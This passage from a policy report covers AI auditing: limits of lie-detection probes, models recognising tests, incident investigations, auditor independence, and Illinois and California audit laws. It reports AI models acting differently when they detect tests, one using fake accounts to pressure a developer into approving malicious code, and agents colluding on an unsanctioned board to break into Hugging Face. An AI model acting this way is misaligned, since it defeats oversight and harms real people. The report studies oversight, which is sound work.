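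These scores apply to the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which researchers instructed the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the training examples. An auditor looking for a form of deception that nobody has yet described would also have no examples of it to train probes on.

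If lies are rare, even the best probe would raise mostly false alarms. A score of 0.98 is consistent with catching 93% of lies while wrongly flagging 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, the probe would flag 93 of them along with nearly 7,000 honest replies. Only about one flag in 76 would be a lie, and someone would have to sort the lies from the false alarms.

The study did not vary access to weights, training data, company records or staff, so its finding that access has diminishing returns applies only to a model's internal layers. Other probe designs might also do better with the same resources. The results still support the study's main recommendation that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

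### When a system recognises the test

Even with full access, an auditor will get misleading results if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model fails on a share *q* of real uses, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Its failure rate in tests will then be only (1 − *r*)*q*. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on that rate. If the model recognises 90% of tests, the bound on its real failure rate is ten times higher, at 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound on real failures. More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because the model can recognise those too.

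Auditors can make tests more realistic, examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed the test, or study records of real use, but each method is imperfect. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was because of better training or because the models had noticed that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). How the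 models can be expected to behave in real use depends on which explanation is right.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nobody can be hurt may take less care. In the four incidents Anthropic examined, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems.

A company can also change its behaviour for an audit. It might supply a safer version of the model, tighten its monitoring for the week or prepare its staff. An auditor can counter a model swap by checking that the model under test is the one in use. Unannounced checks help with the monitoring and staff preparation. If a company breaks its own monitoring rule on 10% of days, it can easily comply on the date of a scheduled inspection. Twelve inspections on random days would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of catching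 at least one violation.

Frequent checks also shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed. If faults appear on random days and every check finds them, a yearly audit will detect a fault after six months on average and a monthly one after about two weeks. Brundage and colleagues would vary the timing by subject. Auditors would look closely at governance and safety culture from time to time, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated tools to watch settings that change daily. Automated tools, however, detect only what someone has designed them to look for.

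### Investigating after an incident

Unlike a scheduled audit, which looks for problems that may not exist, an investigation works backwards from a known event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

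A scheduled audit would probably not produce such a detailed account, because nobody would have known which logs to read. But an investigation cannot show how often agents do this when nobody notices, and it comes too late to prevent the harm. It can also be as restricted as any audit. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

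### Objections to deep access

Companies worry that outsiders will leak valuable secrets. Researchers have shown that even black-box access can be enough to extract training data or train an imitation of a model, and an auditor inside the company would see far more. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although the heads of both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. The precautions under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

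Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves a conflict over what to publish, because details that show how dangerous a model is would sometimes also help a competitor. Observers could also discourage staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

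Few people can do this work, and a rule against working at several companies at once would make them scarcer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and consortia that pool specialists from different organisations. Anthropic has announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a large consultancy that could add staff quickly.

Auditing also lacks agreed methods, which more staff would not provide. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. If that is right, a detailed public account of the evidence is more useful at this stage than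 an auditor's verdict, because other researchers can use it to develop better methods. Heavy redaction therefore hinders that research as well as the audit itself.

Some critics doubt that an auditor can be an effective check on a company that can dismiss it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR also faces suspicion over effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and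 has long been concerned with risks from AI. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to the movement.

METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. It has twice publicly judged the company's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic continued to work with it and expanded its access. This doesn't show what would happen if METR found a risk serious enough to delay a profitable product. Outside experts have tried to strengthen evaluators' position by setting conditions for embedded work in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. Such rules would make it harder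 to shop for a friendly auditor, but only a legal duty would stop a company from ending an audit altogether. Some legislators have begun to impose one.

Finally, attention to catastrophes can draw effort away from harms that are already happening. METR's review of misalignment would not help the city council decide whether its benefits chatbot misleads disabled tenants. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is broader, covering misuse, information security, unintended behaviour such as false medical information, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. But its auditors would examine the developer of the underlying model, so they would be unlikely to notice that a city had closed its telephone line or that an employer had set a hiring tool's cutoff too high. Separate audits of deployers could cover those harms, if somebody pays for them and the few qualified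 experts are not all working inside a handful of AI companies.

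## Illinois and California: laws on audits and auditors

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, so they will no longer be free to stop the audits when they dislike the results. California passed two laws in 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one. In both states, the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has already failed badly in financial auditing.

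### The Illinois audit duty

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state House had voted for it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already had safety and reporting duties for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add an independent audit, according to a law firm's note to clients (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

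The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to have an auditor if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and if the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The Act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If the benefits chatbot wrongly turned away thousands of tenants, the Act would not require its vendor or the city to have an audit.

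From 1 January 2028, each covered company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it runs internally. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these duties and related ones, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material without redactions, but can require the auditor to read it on their premises and can restrict note-taking.

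| What the audit report must contain | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Whether the company substantially complied | The overall verdict |
| Material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations | Where the company broke its rules |
| An assessment of internal controls | Whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules |
| The audit team and any conflicts of interest | Who did the work, and what might bias them |
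| The methods and the kinds of information reviewed | How thoroughly the auditor looked |
| The lead auditor's signature | Who certifies the result |

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may first redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. The state also receives the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may initially see no more than the public does. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that redactions can hide important evidence. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

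Violations of the Act include skipping the audit, misleading the public about risk and failing to follow the company's own framework. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but a deviation described in the report can be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so bad publicity may worry it more than the penalty. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

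### Compliance with a framework the company wrote

Unless the law requires a company to follow its published safety policy, breaking that policy usually risks little more than bad publicity. Illinois's SB 315 makes following the policy a legal duty and requires the company to pay an auditor to look for breaches that the state would probably not discover. California's 2025 law on frontier developers also requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but it does not require an auditor to check that they do.

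How much the audit reveals depends on what the company promised. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run every conversation through filters against biological weapons, and the auditor finds that conversations with contractors went unfiltered, as happened at Anthropic. The auditor would have to report the gap if it was material, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the company had promised to filter only customers' conversations, the same conduct would comply.

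The law may therefore expose a cautious company that makes specific promises to more legal risk than a less cautious one that makes vague promises. For example, developer A might promise to have outside biologists test every model before release, while developer B promises to "seek expert input as appropriate". If A tests nineteen models but releases the twentieth two days before the biologists finish, and B releases twenty models without outside tests, an auditor could report a material deviation by A and none by B, although B took the greater risk. Lawyers might therefore advise companies to promise less.

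Some provisions discourage empty promises. Every framework must address ten topics, and the attorney general could argue that one too vague to describe the company's approach does not comply. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so journalists and competitors can criticise it. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail. But the Act sets no minimum level of safety, and the recommendations it requires concern how to comply with the framework, not how to improve it.

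When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it judged whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion about risk, but its judgment had no legal force. An Illinois auditor could find that a company followed every step of its framework even if METR considered the resulting evidence far from adequate. The Act also does not specify how deeply the auditor must investigate, so audits at different AI Assurance Levels could satisfy it.

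There is no agreed method for judging whether a frontier model is safe enough, so legislators could reasonably argue that a compliance audit is the most they could require in 2026. But they could also have asked auditors to list serious risks that the framework does not address, which auditors can do without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Models below the threshold

The 10²⁶ threshold may leave out some of the most capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company used less computing than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier (reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A company needs an audit if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but its framework has to cover only the models above it.

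McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's 2025 law. Since June 2026, it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes the company trains models more efficiently.

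Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every six months, a tenfold cut would offset about 20 months of this progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Both are harder to measure than computing power but more directly related to the risk.

### California's two laws

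StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who builds or uses AI to undergo an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also set procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or weak cybersecurity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but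 the website's summary still describes an earlier version that included a new state commission.

IVOs can assess any AI system, so the vendor of the benefits chatbot could hire one and keep the findings private. An IVO's yearly report to the agency and the legislature has to describe its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to include the results of its assessments.

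AB 1405 concerns a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, the final version requires anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" to join a state registry first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Covered audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Journalists and academics who test a product from outside, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, would probably not need to register. Few audits will fall under the registry unless other California laws create a need for them.

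To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists the laws it audits under and describes its methods. Registration does not test competence, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor's report to its client must describe the audit's limitations, including any important evidence the auditor could not get. Such disclosure would have been useful in New York, where vendors often withheld data from auditors of hiring tools. AB 1405 does not require the client to publish the report.

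The fees could keep small auditors out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a university group. The final programme may cost less, and the legislature could subsidise it.

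Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's IVO criteria are due and a year before the registry is due, so the first Illinois auditors may have neither credential. Illinois law requires only "demonstrated competence".

### An audit as evidence in a lawsuit

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge should not exclude the audit as irrelevant, and the company cannot win the case merely by producing it.

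Suppose a disabled tenant loses her flat because the chatbot gave her a wrong answer. She sues the vendor, and the vendor shows the jury a recent audit. Her lawyer can ask whether the auditor tested the chatbot on questions about disability, which version the auditor tested, and who chose the questions. If the auditor had warned about such errors and the vendor had ignored the warning, the audit would help the tenant instead.

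How much weight a jury should give a passed audit depends on how often careless companies also pass. Suppose a jury initially thinks a vendor is equally likely to have been careful or careless. If 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would pass, the vendor's pass should raise the jury's estimate that it was careful from 50% to 60%. If only 10% of careless companies would pass, the estimate should rise to 90%. An easy audit is therefore weak evidence even when its result is accurate. Jurors will rarely know these percentages.

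Other legislators have considered giving companies more protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill numbered SB 3444, would in its original form shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A victim who could prove only ordinary carelessness would recover no damages from the developer. California's rule allows that claim and still gives companies some reason to get audited before anyone sues them.

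### Financial auditing after Enron

An audit firm with thousands of clients can still give in to one of them. The US energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was among its biggest clients, and the partners in charge had strong reasons to keep it.

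Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Public companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors now choose the auditor, rather than the managers whose accounts are being examined. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors and is funded by fees from public companies. The table compares these rules with those for AI auditors.

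| | Auditors of US public companies | Illinois SB 315 | California IVOs (SB 813) | California registered auditors (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Independent directors | The developer | The client | The client |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Banned | No explicit ban, but no interest that would impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | Many consulting services banned | No explicit rule | General duty to manage conflicts | Banned |
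| Moving between auditor and client | One-year wait for some senior posts | No rule | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; one-year wait for some former client staff |
| Change of lead auditor | At least every five years | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Who supervises auditors | A board that inspects and fines them | Nobody in particular | The agency, which can end a designation | The agency, which can remove them from the registry |

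An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit is finished. Licensed accountants can satisfy California's independence rules by following those of their own profession.

Some financial audits are still unreliable despite the reforms after Enron. In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. The figure still shows that even a licensed profession with detailed rules needs someone to check its work. Neither Illinois nor California has a comparable programme of routine inspections for AI auditors.

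### Standards, a profession and liability

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules written by an outside board. Under SB 315, the developer writes most of the rules that the auditor applies. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards yet exist for testing whether a model could escape human control. The ISO certificates available today concern management systems.

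AI auditing also isn't an established profession. An opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), argues that the Illinois law describes a profession "that does not exist". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the argument for professionalising it. Accountants have exams, licences and disciplinary boards, but their licensing doesn't involve testing whether they can recognise a misaligned model, so an accounting firm would still need to bring in technical experts.

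Finally, a careless AI auditor risks less than a careless financial auditor. Investors can sue a financial auditor who approves false accounts. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. SB 315 penalises the developer but not the auditor. Under AB 1405, the main sanctions are removal from the registry and referral to other authorities. Victims might be able to sue an auditor under general laws on negligence or fraud, but neither state created a specific right to do so.

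More liability would also have drawbacks. A non-profit with a budget of $20 million could not pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe, and it might stop auditing or heavily qualify every finding for fear of a lawsuit. Companies may also sue researchers for testing their systems uninvited. A report by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, describes a workshop at which experts called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Legislators could protect anyone who tests in good faith and make paid auditors liable for reckless or dishonest reports, with a cap that insurers would be willing to cover.

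### Who should do the auditing

Besides letting companies choose and pay their auditors, a state can pay auditors from a common fund, send its own inspectors or combine several methods.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | The state needs few experts of its own | Auditors may go easy on a client to keep it |
| A common fund pays, and an official assigns the auditor | Pleasing the company brings no extra work | Someone independent has to set fees and check quality |
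| Government inspectors | They have legal powers and no clients to lose | Experts are scarce, and politicians can cut budgets or interfere |
| Public and private auditors share the work | Each can do what suits it best | Each may assume that the other has checked something |

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence for a common fund, from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them fixed fees from a fund, checked their work with repeat measurements and later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The results support the combination of changes, but they cannot show how much the source of the money mattered. Repeat measurements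 are also easier to make for pollution than for the risk that a model will deceive its developer.

Illinois could fund such a system through SB 315, which already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law. The state could add audit fees to those charges, keep a list of qualified firms, and assign one to each developer. Developers would probably object that an official might assign a firm they don't trust with their secrets, so the state could let each developer reject one or two firms for good reasons.

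Auditors can also protect their independence by not relying on developers for income. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood says that losing its official relationships with AI companies would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence. An auditing firm whose only clients are three frontier developers could lose a third of its income if it gave one of them a failing audit. Few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so a specialised auditor would find it hard to spread this risk across more clients.

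Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide who should examine advanced AI. They found that the best division of work depends on how dangerous a product is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. All three favour government involvement in tests of a frontier model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance audits, security audits and black-box tests. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff, comparable to nuclear safety.

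Under this division, SB 315 gives private auditors a suitable task, since checking compliance with a framework is mainly a governance audit. But Illinois has no public body to run the sensitive model tests that Stein and colleagues would assign to government. The think tank interface similarly recommends that Europe use public funding to build a market of outside assessors and expand testing capacity inside governments.

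Public auditors are not always reliable. New York City's department missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found at the same companies. The Dutch Court of Audit has done better, with legal independence and a staff whose main job is auditing. In a mixed system, a public body could repeat some private audits, which would give private auditors a reason to be careful.

### What companies and campaigners want

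AI companies increasingly support compulsory audits in principle. OpenAI has endorsed the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies the bill as H.R. 9925 and describes it as what could be the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

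Companies can mean different things by "third-party assessment". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term to include work in which outsiders add expertise or staff to a developer's own testing. This can improve the tests, but an expert who helps run them cannot judge their quality independently. A law that required only "third-party assessment" might let companies count such help as an audit.

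Business groups such as BSA have mostly worried about cost and immature standards. SB 813 partly addresses the cost by requiring the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. They suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028.

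Safety campaigners see SB 315 as a minimum. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Virginia's HB 797 is part of the same movement for outside verification of AI. The coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with financial accounting firms. The comparison is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it is also an argument for subjecting AI auditors to the supervision and liability that financial auditors face.

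Civil-rights groups have more reservations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise. It also warns that assessors still struggle to design tests that measure what they are meant to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. SB 315 covers only catastrophic risks, which excludes discrimination in hiring or housing. SB 813 allows other risks to be considered, but its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety, while the agency has to consult consumer, labour and civil-society groups only "as appropriate". People affected by everyday systems could therefore have little influence on the criteria.

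### Bills and pledges of December 2026

California lawmakers introduced the ASSURE Act on 7 December 2026. The bill would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's existing rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). State officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, names two AI safety groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors.

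That power would give an auditor's warning a much stronger consequence than a $3 million penalty, because a developer could lose months of work. Officials would need to be confident in the warning, since acting on a false alarm could cause that loss needlessly, and missing a real danger could be worse. Auditors inside the company could supply evidence faster than a yearly audit, if they can report to the state without the company's permission.

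OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. If the auditor reports to that committee and not to the managers responsible for the models, this would resemble one of the reforms after Enron.

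SB 315 lets a company follow a federal law or official guidance instead if the Illinois agency designates it and it requires independent audits at least about as strict as the state's. The White House promises would not meet the audit condition, but a strong version of the FRONTIER Act might. Congress could also override the states. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years after it takes effect, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. If Congress passed it in 2027 and courts applied it to SB 315, the first compulsory audits in Illinois could not begin before 2030.
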